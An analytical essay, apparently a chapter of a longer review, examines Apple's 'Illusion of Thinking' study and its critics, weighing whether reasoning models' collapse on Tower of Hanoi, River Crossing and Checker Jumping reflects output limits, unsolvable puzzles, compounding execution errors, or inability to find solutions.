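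The measurements support narrower claims. Several models released in early 2025 became less accurate as these puzzles grew, and their reasoning effort stopped increasing before they ran out of tokens. Calling the limit fundamental would require some reason to think that different training could not move it, but the experiments compared models as their developers had released them and did not vary their training.

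Within each puzzle, the study tested whether a model's success on small instances extended to larger ones, which is one kind of generalization. A model might solve a familiar puzzle however long the solution is and still be unable to solve an unfamiliar puzzle with a short one. The study's conclusion about "generalizable" problem-solving would need evidence about unfamiliar puzzles, which changing the number of disks doesn't provide.

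The researchers acknowledged that their puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning tasks and may not represent real-world problems or problems that require a lot of knowledge. They also noted that they could use most of the models only through the companies' interfaces, so they couldn't examine what happened inside those models. They warned that checking each step with a simulator may not work in less structured subjects, where there is no exact test of whether a step is valid.

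The researchers also suggested why Claude solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle but failed the 11-move River Crossing. Examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs may be scarce on the web, in which case the models would have had few to memorize in training. The researchers inferred this scarcity from the models' performance without counting examples, so the performance isn't independent evidence for it. If they are right, River Crossing tests the ability to find a solution better than Hanoi does, because the models would have had less to recall.

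### What changed after June 2025

Critics objected to the experiments in the June 2025 version. For example, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, accepted the collapse as a compelling finding but argued that features of the experiments had confounded the conclusion. *Output limits, unsolvable puzzles and answers in code* assesses these objections. Apple's researchers later revised the paper, and some of the changes affect which numbers we should rely on.

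In the revision, the researchers removed the results for Hanoi with more than 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs, sizes that critics had said required solutions too long to write out or were impossible to solve. The collapses don't depend on those results, since accuracy on Hanoi had already fallen to near zero by nine disks and the models failed River Crossing at three pairs. The researchers also changed the examples in the text to match. The original illustrated inconsistent first mistakes in Hanoi by comparing 15 disks with eight, and the revision compares 12 with ten.

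They also tested whether the random drawing of tokens had caused the collapse, since even a small chance of drawing a bad token at each step could ruin a long answer. When they ran R1 at a temperature of zero, it still collapsed, and on smaller puzzles than before. It collapsed at eight disks instead of nine in Hanoi, and at four blocks instead of 30 in Blocks World.

This does show that random draws weren't the main cause, but the Blocks World result needs careful reading because, at a temperature of zero, repeated attempts at the same puzzle should give practically the same answer. The score at each size is then close to either 0% or 100%, depending on whether that answer is right. A model that would succeed in 44.1% of randomly sampled attempts can easily score zero, so the "collapse" at four blocks may be little more than one wrong answer counted many times. A temperature of zero also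 doesn't prevent every slip, because the model will still write a wrong token whenever that token is the most probable one.

In the revision, the researchers also respond to critics who had argued that River Crossing is harder than Hanoi because it offers more choices at each step. They answer that the space of possible 11-move River Crossing solutions is vastly smaller than that of 255-move Hanoi solutions. They add that a model's performance depends on its training data as well as a puzzle's computational difficulty, and that they meant N mainly to track performance within one puzzle. This restriction is sensible, but it makes the contrast between 31 moves and 11 less useful as evidence about reasoning in general.

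The researchers softened some of their wording in the revision but kept their main conclusions. In June, they described the rise and fall of thinking tokens as a consistent pattern across all three reasoning models. They now call it a common pattern across most experiments. The original abstract, still on Apple's website, ends with "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", and the revised one omits "crucial" and "true". In the revised abstract, the researchers still report a complete collapse in accuracy, and in the revised appendix they still attribute the failures to fundamental limitations in the models' ability to apply an algorithm consistently as a puzzle grows.

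## Output limits, unsolvable puzzles and answers in code

Premise 2 is that the test itself does not cause the collapse. The best-known objection is a short comment by Opus and Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, dated June 10, only days after Apple's paper. They argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the token budget and that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. They also reported that models did well on a large Hanoi puzzle when allowed to answer with a program.

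### The status of the comment

The first author, "C. Opus", is Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic. The second, Alex Lawsen, worked on AI policy at the funding organization Open Philanthropy. The byline confused some readers. Blackman (2025), in the trade-press article *Anthropic fires back*, at first presented the comment as Anthropic's answer to Apple and later corrected this.

In a later published explanation, quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen wrote that he had intended the comment as "obvious satire". A researcher then told him that reviewers regularly saw conference submissions of about this quality, and Lawsen realized that many people could not tell his joke from a serious paper. He concluded that he had "messed up".

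Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed the comment as an error-ridden joke and thought Apple's conclusions still looked basically correct. Kellogg also called it a joke but thought it had found real problems in Apple's study, and the two judgments are compatible. Whether Lawsen was joking matters for claims that rest on his word, such as the results of his code test, but much less for arithmetic and the solvability of a puzzle, which anyone can check.

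### Does the answer fit into the budget?

In Apple's format, a Hanoi move is three numbers in brackets: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. Lawsen's revised version of the comment allows about 10 tokens for each move. A complete list for N disks then takes about 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens, and we can compare that with the 64,000 that Apple allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Complete lists that fit into 64,000 |
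|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 3 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |

With 13 disks or more, the full list of moves would not fit in the token budget, so even a perfect solver would have scored zero. For o3-mini, whose budget Opus and Lawsen give as 100,000 tokens, this happens from 14 disks. The objection is correct about the largest puzzles in Apple's original paper. But accuracy had already collapsed by eight or nine disks, and the list of moves for eight disks uses only 4% of the budget.

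Khan and colleagues estimated 8 tokens per move, which also puts the limit at 13 disks. They said this matched the failure points in Apple's data, but R1 collapsed at nine. They added that thinking uses another 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, so the real limit must be lower than 13. Their own figures don't support this either, because twelve disks would need 32,760 tokens for the moves and at most 20,000 for thinking, leaving more than 11,000 unused.

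A better argument for a lower limit is that Apple also prompted models to write complete lists during their thinking. A model that did so would write the 12-disk list in both its thinking and its answer, using 81,900 tokens. The budget might therefore have caused the failures at 12 disks, and perhaps at 11 for a model that also checked its work. It can't have caused failures at eight, where a model could write out the solution two dozen times.

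The first version of the comment seemed to show that the limit took effect exactly where accuracy collapsed. Opus and Lawsen assumed that the format required a model to write out the full sequence of moves again at each step. That makes the number of tokens grow with the square of the number of moves:

T(N) ≈ 5 × (2^N − 1)^2 + C

The 5 is the assumed number of tokens per move, and C stands for whatever else the model writes. They used this formula to derive a maximum of seven or eight disks for Claude and R1 and eight for o3-mini.

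The assumption was wrong because Apple's prompt asks for one complete list of moves per proposed solution, not a new copy after every move, so there is no reason to square the number of moves. The formula also doesn't give the limits that the comment derives from it. Seven disks would need 80,645 tokens, so the maximum would be six disks for Claude and R1 and seven for o3-mini. Apple's measurements also contradict the formula, because R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks with a fifth of the tokens that the formula requires. Lawsen admitted errors in the first draft when he revised the comment.

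### Stopping early

Without the squared term, the token limit can't explain the collapse at eight disks. Lawsen's fallback explanation is that models can continue the solution but stop early to keep the answer short. The comment's evidence is a Twitter post by a user called scaling01, who repeated the Hanoi test and got a reply containing the words "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Apple's simulator would mark such an answer wrong, and Opus and Lawsen objected that such a program can't distinguish a model that is unable to solve a puzzle from one that can solve it but doesn't list every move.

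The output limit doesn't explain most of the failures, which weakens this objection to premise 2. In their reply to critics, Shojaee and colleagues pointed out that the first mistake usually comes long before the limit. With eight disks, it typically comes by about move 50, which is only 500 tokens into the list at 10 tokens per move.

A model that runs out of space, or stops because the list is getting long, leaves a correct but unfinished list. Neither kind of stopping produces a wrong move near the beginning, so Apple's reply counts against both versions of the objection for every answer that contains such a mistake. It doesn't show how many of the zeros came from answers that broke off, because the typical position of the first mistake describes only the answers that have one. A separate count of unfinished but correct lists would help. Early stopping could also affect the thinking rather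 than the answer, a possibility discussed in *Carrying out a long solution without error*.

### Asking for a few moves at a time

If long answers were the problem, models should do better when asked for shorter ones. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model that Apple had not used. They slightly modified Apple's prompts and ran ten trials of each setting.

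For Tower of Hanoi, they used three to ten disks. They asked the model for a fixed number of moves at a time instead of the whole solution, so no single reply had to be long. Each new prompt started from the position the previous moves had produced, and they continued until the model solved the puzzle or made a mistake.

The success rate still fell as the number of disks rose, and the model failed consistently from about eight disks, close to where Apple's models had collapsed when giving a single long answer. The researchers concluded that output limits could not be the whole explanation. That seems right for this model, although ten failures in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

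Their further conclusion, that the difficulty lies in the "structural complexity" of the puzzle, is less secure. Dividing the answer into short replies removes the output limit, but the model still has to get every reply right. If a tester asks for five moves at a time, eight disks take 51 requests, and a model that handles each one correctly 98% of the time will finish the puzzle in only 36% of trials. The method also makes the model work out where it is in the solution from a half-finished position at each new request, whereas a model writing one long list can follow the recursion from the start and keep its place.

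Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also measured token use. The total fell sharply at eight disks and above, but they warned against reading much into this, because a trial that ends at the first request uses few tokens however hard the puzzle is. The average per request is a better measure. It rose with the number of disks while the model could still solve the puzzle, then fell. They interpreted the fall as an implicit recognition that the task was beyond the model. The fall is hard to explain as an attempt to save space for a long answer, since the requested answer was always short.

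In a second version, two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory. Each one inferred the current position from its partner's latest moves and then proposed the next few. This worked worse, and the pair began to struggle with only four disks, a puzzle that takes 15 moves. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions and never reached the goal, and their token use stayed high.

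Looping is more interesting than an illegal move because it looks like a lack of planning. Every Hanoi move is reversible, so a solver can obey the rules forever without making progress. Any competent search procedure avoids this by recording the positions it has visited. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues took the loops as evidence of a "deeper incapacity" to carry out long strategies. But the model had done better with four disks when it worked alone, so the dialogue must have caused much of the trouble. Two solvers with sensible but different plans can undo each other's moves.

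### Puzzles with no solution

The critics' objection to River Crossing is simpler, and it is correct. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues state that a boat for two can take at most three pairs across, a boat for three can take at most five, and a boat for four can take any number. Apple's original puzzles with six or more pairs used a boat for three, so they were impossible.

A boat for four makes the puzzle easy because two complete pairs can travel together. Two pairs row across, one pair brings the boat back, and the process repeats. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the rule is never broken. Each round trip moves one pair across, and the last crossing moves two, so N pairs take 2N − 3 crossings. A boat for three has room for only one complete pair and one other person. If a pair crosses and the same pair rows back, nothing has changed, so the solver has to split pairs up and keep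 track of who may be left with whom.

Opus and Lawsen compared Apple's scoring of the impossible puzzles to penalizing a SAT solver for returning "unsatisfiable" on a formula that has no solution. A SAT solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. They also claimed that the models scored zero for correctly recognizing that the puzzles were unsolvable. Supporting that claim would require transcripts in which the models said the puzzles were unsolvable, and the comment doesn't quote any.

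Some evidence also suggests that a model's verdict that a puzzle is impossible would mean little. Khan and colleagues gave River Crossing to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini without tools. It failed every puzzle beyond the trivial ones, including five pairs with a boat for three, and in some cases it declared these solvable puzzles logically impossible. If a model calls the puzzle impossible for both five pairs and six, it is right about six only by chance.

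In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues effectively conceded the point, though they did not use the word "unsolvable". They wrote that the puzzle changes considerably at six pairs, where it requires a boat that holds four, and that this makes it "less suitable" for testing planning. Removing the larger puzzles did not change the size at which the models collapsed, because they had already failed at three pairs.

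Khan and colleagues also objected that River Crossing requires a solver to remember who has crossed, and models tend to lose information from earlier in a long text, so an illegal move might result from forgetting. But this limited memory is a property of the model, not a fault in the test, and would affect the model on other tasks too. It might explain why the models failed at River Crossing, but it doesn't bear on premise 2.

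### River Crossing with solvable puzzles only

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment with boats for two, three and four people and between two and 100 pairs, leaving out the impossible combinations. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle reliably with a boat for four, even for 100 pairs, and had little trouble with a boat for two. The hardest settings were four and especially five pairs with a boat for three, which took the most tokens and had the lowest success rates.

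The researchers wrote in their abstract that Apple's River Crossing failures "turn out to hinge upon testing unsolvable configurations". Their data don't support this. The models Apple tested failed with three pairs and a two-person boat, a solvable puzzle that Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently solved. Leaving out puzzles with six or more pairs can't have made the three-pair puzzle easier. Differences between the models are a more likely explanation, but separating their effect from that of changes to the prompt would require running Claude 3.7 Sonnet or R1 under the same conditions. The three-pair puzzle is also the classic form of the jealous husbands puzzle, so a model could have memorized the solution.

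The success with 100 pairs is impressive for the length of the solution. The shortest version of the two-pairs-over, one-pair-back routine takes 197 crossings, and the model wrote about that many without a mistake, so a list of about 200 moves is not in itself too long for it. It failed at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which takes 255 moves, even when it had to supply only a few at a time. The crossing routine, however, never changes, and a solver needs only the number of the next pair to continue it, so once someone has the idea, 100 pairs require no more search than five.

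The difficult settings come closer to a test of search, because a boat for three has no such routine. They are also easy to overlook in an argument about size. A tester who used a boat for four and kept adding pairs would conclude that the model could solve River Crossing at any size, while one who used a boat for three and stopped at five pairs would conclude that it could barely solve the puzzle at all. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reasonably conclude that difficulty depends more on a puzzle's structure than on its size. However, they mistakenly describe puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three as having a broader range of solutions, although by their own rule these have none. *Finding a solution that has to be searched for* discusses what such tight instances, solvable puzzles with very few solutions among many dead ends, can tell us about finding solutions.

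### Answers in code

The last objection is that Apple asked for the wrong kind of answer. Opus and Lawsen gave several models the Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks and asked for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution. A correct answer can be as short as this:

```
function hanoi(n, from, to, spare)
  if n == 0 then return end
  hanoi(n - 1, from, spare, to)
  print(n, from, to)
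  hanoi(n - 1, spare, to, from)
end
```

This function prints all 32,767 moves when called with 15 disks. A model writing them out at 10 tokens each would need about 328,000 tokens, five times Apple's budget. Opus and Lawsen reported that models wrote such functions with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, and took this as proof that the models' reasoning was intact.

The test is weak as an experiment. The comment gives no success rates or numbers of trials, and a footnote explains that the budget was too small to run enough trials for a statistically strong result. The comment also refers to "the same models", but of the four it lists (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5), only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in Apple's main comparison. Still, the claim is easy to believe. Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for teaching recursion, so it would be surprising if a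 model that programs well could not reproduce the solution.

Khan and colleagues argued more broadly that a model that isn't allowed to write and run code has to act as a "human simulator" and write out thousands of steps, when the natural way to solve such a problem is to have a computer do the repetitive part. They compared two OpenAI models that could run Python programs, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training. Both solved River Crossing for two to five pairs, including the version with five pairs and a three-person boat that o4-mini had failed to solve without tools.

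The models typically wrote a breadth-first search for these puzzles. This program lists every position reachable in one crossing, then every new position reachable in two, and so on until it reaches the goal, so the first solution it finds is one of the shortest. With five pairs, there are ten people and a boat, each on one of two banks, which makes at most 2^11, or 2,048, positions, and a computer can search them almost instantly.

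The two models differed on a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o decided that a complete search was infeasible and adopted a plausible but faulty rule for who should cross next. It ran this rule as a program and presented the invalid result as a solution. The model o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but it simulated the plan in Python, found that it failed, and switched to moving people in pairs, which worked.

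Khan and colleagues see this as a difference between carrying out a strategy and being able to revise one. The episode resembles search, since o4-mini proposed a plan, tested it, rejected it and found a better one. But the evidence is a few logged conversations, so we don't know how often either model would behave this way. The puzzle is also easier than it looks, because with a boat for four, the successful plan is the same routine of taking two pairs over and bringing one pair back, which takes 37 crossings for 20 pairs.

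### Apple's reply on tools

Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to examine how models reason, not to get the right answer. Programs that solve these four puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so letting a model write one would not show whether it can understand a problem or apply constraints. They compared the critics to a student who complains about doing integrals by hand in an exam when software could do them, even though the exam is meant to test whether the student understands the method.

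This is a fair defense of the experiment, because a test can exclude tools to isolate one ability. The argument's conclusion covers only a model's own text and computation, so the ban on code doesn't make premise 2 false. The ban does make the answer less significant, because people who use these models for real planning problems usually let them run programs.

The exam comparison fits Tower of Hanoi badly, though. A student who writes down the general method for an integral has shown most of what the exam is meant to test. A model that writes the recursive function has likewise shown that it has the method. Asking it to list 255 moves mainly tests whether it can apply that method 255 times in a row.

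Shojaee and colleagues also asked how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. The results so far suggest that describing a procedure doesn't require carrying out hundreds of steps without a mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails to list the moves for eight disks but, if Lawsen's informal test is right, writes a correct program for 15.

### Does a correct program show search or recall?

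A model that answers Tower of Hanoi with the six lines above is almost certainly recalling them, since they appear in slightly different forms in many textbooks and tutorials. Its answer shows that it has learned the solution, which is evidence against the view that the Hanoi collapse came from an inability to find one, but not that it could have found the solution if nobody had published it.

Breadth-first search on River Crossing is a less clear case. The program does the searching, and it would find a solution even if no one had ever written about the puzzle. The model still has to translate the puzzle into code and choose the algorithm, but it may have recalled both, because River Crossing is a common programming exercise.

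Shojaee and colleagues say that tools become valuable where the code for a problem is unknown and has to be developed, and such problems would make a better test. If the disks in Tower of Hanoi start in a scrambled arrangement, for example, the function above will soon print an illegal move, but a breadth-first search will still succeed. Eight disks have 3^8, or 6,561, legal arrangements, so the search needs to examine at most that many. If a model reliably wrote correct search programs for puzzles with unpublished rules, recall of particular solutions couldn't explain its success.

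Even then, the program would do most of the searching, and the method would fail once there were too many positions, unless the model found a better way to describe the problem. The puzzle with 20 pairs is a small example. If a program tracks all 40 people and the boat separately, there are up to 2^41 positions, or about 2.2 trillion, and GPT-4o's answer that a complete search was infeasible would be correct. But the pairs are interchangeable, so a program only needs to count how many are together on the left bank, how many are together on the right, and how many are split in each of the two possible ways. That leaves at most 3,542 positions, including the location of the boat, which a breadth-first search can easily cover.

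## Carrying out a long solution without error

According to premise 3, the models fail because they can't find solutions. This is doubtful for Tower of Hanoi, because the recursive solution appears in many textbooks, and models that can't list all the moves can still write a program that uses it. Even a solver with the right method fails Apple's test if it gets a single move wrong, and the risk of an error rises quickly with the number of disks.

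### How small errors produce a cliff

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, given that all its earlier moves were right. This is its per-move accuracy. If p stays the same throughout the list, the chance of two correct moves in a row is p × p, and the chance of a complete correct list for N disks is

p^(2^N − 1)

| Disks | Moves | Success if p = 0.99 | Success if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
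| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | practically 0 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 1.7% |

With an error rate of 1% per move, the success rate falls from 73% at five disks to less than 1% at nine. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the new success rate is the old one squared, times the 0.99 chance of getting one more move right. Squaring barely changes a high success rate (0.97 becomes 0.94) but greatly reduces a lower one (0.28 becomes 0.08). A graph of success rate against number of disks therefore drops steeply, even though the error rate per move stays the same.

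Cutting the error rate to a tenth moves the cliff by only three disks or so. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the calculation around and asked how many steps H a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 has a 50% chance of completing H = 69 steps without error. If p is 0.999, H is 693. An improvement that looks tiny on a test of single steps therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

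The same formula predicts where the first mistake will come. If p is 0.99, half of all attempts at puzzles with more than seven disks go wrong by move 69. Among failed attempts only, the median first mistake comes at move 62 with eight disks and move 69 with ten.

### How well this fits Apple's results

A steady error rate is enough to explain why DeepSeek's R1 collapsed where it did. R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks, which implies a per-move accuracy of 99.3%, or one mistake in about 150 moves. At that rate it should solve 3.3% of attempts with nine disks. It would then have a 43% chance of failing all 25 attempts, so its score of zero is unsurprising.

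The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking are harder to explain. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means 95%, a constant error rate per move would give it 66% accuracy with eight disks, but its accuracy had already collapsed at that size. Its per-move accuracy must have been lower on the longer puzzles, either because it made more mistakes deep into a long text or because it approached these puzzles differently from the start.

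The first mistakes occur roughly where an error rate near 1% would predict. Shojaee and colleagues put the typical first mistake near move 50 with eight disks and near move 100 with ten, where the simple model predicts 62 and 69. With 25 attempts at each size, random variation could easily shift a median by 20 moves, so these figures don't rule out a single error rate.

They also found that models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. A constant error rate could also produce this pattern. If each move has a 0.99 probability of being correct, 39% of attempts go wrong within 50 moves and 37% get past move 100, so a random pair of attempts, one at each size, would show the pattern about one time in seven. But a constant error rate could not explain the results if models consistently failed earlier with 12 disks, because the two solutions begin with the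 same 1,023 moves.

The simple model also cannot explain the collapse at a temperature of zero. It treats every mistake as random, but R1 still collapsed at eight disks when its moves were not drawn at random. This makes sense if some positions are harder for R1 than others. Suppose that at one position R1 gives the right move a probability of 40% and a wrong move 60%. At a temperature of zero it will always choose the wrong move there, whereas with random draws it will choose the right one in 40% of attempts. This would also explain why R1 did slightly better with random draws. We should therefore think of p as an average over easy and hard positions.

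### Why supplying the algorithm would not help

In the simple model, success depends only on the number of moves and the accuracy of each one. Telling a reasoning model a method it already knows changes neither, so if execution limits performance, we should expect the collapse to happen at the same puzzle size. Apple's researchers found this when they put the recursive procedure in the prompt. The result surprised them, but the blogger Sean Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, thought it was obvious because the algorithm appears many times in the training data.

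A different description of the same solution might have helped, though. The recursion is hard to follow by hand because the solver has to remember which transfers are unfinished, and with eight disks there can be eight at once, each inside the next. Another rule requires the solver to remember only whether the last move involved the smallest disk. If it didn't, the solver moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise (left to middle, middle to right, right to left). If it did, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. With two disks, this puts the smaller disk on the middle peg, the larger on the right peg and the smaller on top of it, which solves the puzzle. The rule works for any even number of disks, and for an odd number the smallest disk moves counterclockwise instead.

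Someone using this rule needs to know only the current position and the previous move. Apple's experiment shows that giving models the recursive algorithm doesn't raise per-move accuracy by much, but it doesn't rule out that other instructions would.

### Supplying the plan and measuring the rest

Sinha and colleagues argued that the models Apple tested must have known the correct plan, since they followed it for many moves before failing. This isn't conclusive, because the first 63 moves of the eight-disk solution are the complete six-disk solution. A model that had memorized only the six-disk solution would also get past move 50. The ability to write the recursion as a program is better evidence that models know the method.

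Their own experiments avoid the problem by using a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "river" stands for 12 and "stone" for −30, the totals after these two words are 12 and −18. The word sequence provides the plan and the dictionary all the necessary knowledge, so any failure must come from execution.

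Sinha and colleagues first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be about 4.5% per turn, far above the rate on the first word. The researchers confirmed that accuracy fell as the task went on.

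To find out why, they rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the record was entirely correct, so length alone did some harm. It fell further as they added more mistakes. They call this effect of mistakes self-conditioning, and suggest it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong answers another wrong answer is more likely. Very large models, with more than 200 billion parameters, lost almost no accuracy when a long record was correct but still got worse when it contained mistakes.

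Self-conditioning is difficult to apply to Tower of Hanoi because Apple's scoring counts an answer as failed at its first wrong move, and the list contains no earlier mistakes that could have caused that move. Self-conditioning could still matter if the model wrote a faulty list while thinking and then relied on it in the answer.

Other evidence suggests that reasoning models largely avoid the effect. When Sinha and colleagues ran Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. However, these models could think again before each new total, whereas the models Apple tested had to write hundreds of moves after a single period of thinking. The results therefore don't show whether a bad draft leads to a bad answer.

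In a last experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list that they could add up with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps in a single turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

DeepSeek's R1 managed more than 100 steps, while V3, answering without written reasoning, managed only a handful. Assuming a constant error rate, GPT-5's score implies one mistake in nearly 10,000 steps. If Hanoi moves were as easy for it as these additions, GPT-5 would have a better than 80% chance of solving the 11-disk puzzle without a mistake.

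Hanoi moves are probably harder to carry out than additions. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so a network could in principle add many numbers in parallel, but each Hanoi move depends on the position left by the previous one. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated their test with products of small matrices, where order matters. Models that answered directly could not multiply even two matrices, and written reasoning again helped a great deal. Even so, a model that adds reliably might still be poor at keeping track of disks. The researchers describe success at their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

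### A million moves, one at a time

If small errors cause the collapse, correcting them should remove it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this with 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves has about a 1 in 10^456 chance of completing them all correctly.

They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, and asked for one move per call. Each prompt contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and the clockwise rule for choosing the next move. The model replied with a move and the resulting position, and a program put both in the next prompt. The prompts left out the rest of the puzzle's history, so they did not grow as the solution progressed.

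For every move, the program collected several replies and treated them as votes. It stopped when one answer was three votes ahead of every other. To see how much this helps, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that puts the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong exchanged, that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The winning side has k more votes than the losing side, so the first sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as probable as its mirror image. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

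p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If p is 0.99, a lead of three gives odds of 970,299 to 1 that each move is correct. Over a million moves, we would still expect about one mistake, and the chance of making none is 34%. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long tasks need few extra votes. For gpt-4.1-mini, which made roughly one mistake in 1,000 moves, the researchers calculated that a lead of three would be enough.

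The program also discarded replies that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Long replies tended to be confused, and the chance of a wrong move rose to about 10% once a reply passed about 700 tokens.

The system solved the puzzle without a mistake. In preliminary tests, the error rate for single moves stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased. This supports the assumption of a constant p, at least when the model handles each move separately.

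However, humans supplied nearly all of the method. They divided the puzzle into single moves, wrote the rule for choosing each one, carried the position from call to call, and designed the voting. Their program rejected any reply whose position did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. They also knew the right answers in advance, which let them measure error rates on sample moves and choose a suitable lead for the voting. The model only had to apply a short rule to a given position. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the ability to execute instructions, not to have insights about how to solve a problem.

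The experiment therefore can't show that language models can find solutions. But it is strong evidence against premise 3 for Tower of Hanoi, because the collapse disappeared even though the model was no better at finding solutions. Apple's researchers had also supplied a method, without success, so the improvement must come from some combination of the simpler rule, the separate calls, the filter and the votes. The experiment changed all four at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

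Move 10,241 nearly went wrong. It needed 18 votes, far more than any other move, because many replies contained the same mistake. In those replies, the model mistook the bottom disk on the right peg for the top one and concluded that disk 13 could go there, when the correct move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one, and here it was only slightly more common.

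### Mistakes that voting can't correct

On other puzzles such moves are a serious obstacle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave several reasoning models the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping and measured the error rate at every step. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini was at most 8% at every step. In Checker Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time once there were 12 or more checkers on each side. GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, had such steps with 15 checkers on each side.

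When a model usually makes the same mistake on a step, requiring a larger lead in the vote makes the right answer less likely to win. If the model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the right answer has a 23% chance of getting three votes ahead first, and a 2% chance of getting ten ahead first. A model that solves each step in a separate call also cannot discover the mistake later, so a single hard step is enough to ruin the whole solution.

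The hard steps mostly differed between models, which suggests that they reflect quirks of the models rather than especially difficult parts of the puzzle. This fits the results for R1 at a temperature of zero.

Pushkin and Abbé found that a model often gets a hard step right if it has to write the next eight moves instead of one, apparently because a wrong move leads to contradictions that it can detect and correct. Their method, LEAD, first asks for the next move several times and accepts it if all the replies agree. If they don't, it collects eight-move continuations from the current and previous positions, discards any that conflict with moves already made, and takes a vote among the rest. Using LEAD, o4-mini solved Checker Jumping with up to 13 checkers a side (195 moves), but it failed beyond 11 a side (143 moves) when asked only for single moves.

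The model looks ahead and may reject a move because of where it leads, which somewhat resembles search. But the prompt already contained the correct strategy, so looking ahead helped the model apply that strategy rather than discover one.

GPT-5.2's results complicate the case for separate calls, because it did better on the larger puzzles when it could write as many moves as it wanted before restarting from the new position. If its first move was right, the following ones usually were too. Correct steps seem to make further correct steps more likely, the reverse of the effect that Sinha and colleagues found.

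On Checker Jumping, the models Apple tested failed on solutions of about ten moves, even with a search program in the prompt. In the LEAD experiments, o4-mini was given the actual strategy and could carry out well over 100 moves, one at a time. Such a model can evidently execute fifteen moves, so the models Apple tested may well have failed because they couldn't find the solution. Premise 3 could then be false for Tower of Hanoi and true for Checker Jumping. The comparison is loose, because o4-mini is newer than those models and worked under easier conditions.

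Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy in their experiments with GPT-5.2, so these differ from Apple's main test in more than the model used. They also ran both OpenAI models at low reasoning effort, so the point at which these models failed may not be the limit of what they can do.

### Keeping track of the disks, or of the plan

Perhaps the models fail because they lose track of where the disks are. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* by having a program track the disks for the model. The model issued a command for each move, and the program blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The model could also see all its previous moves, but the researchers did not give it a method for solving the puzzle.

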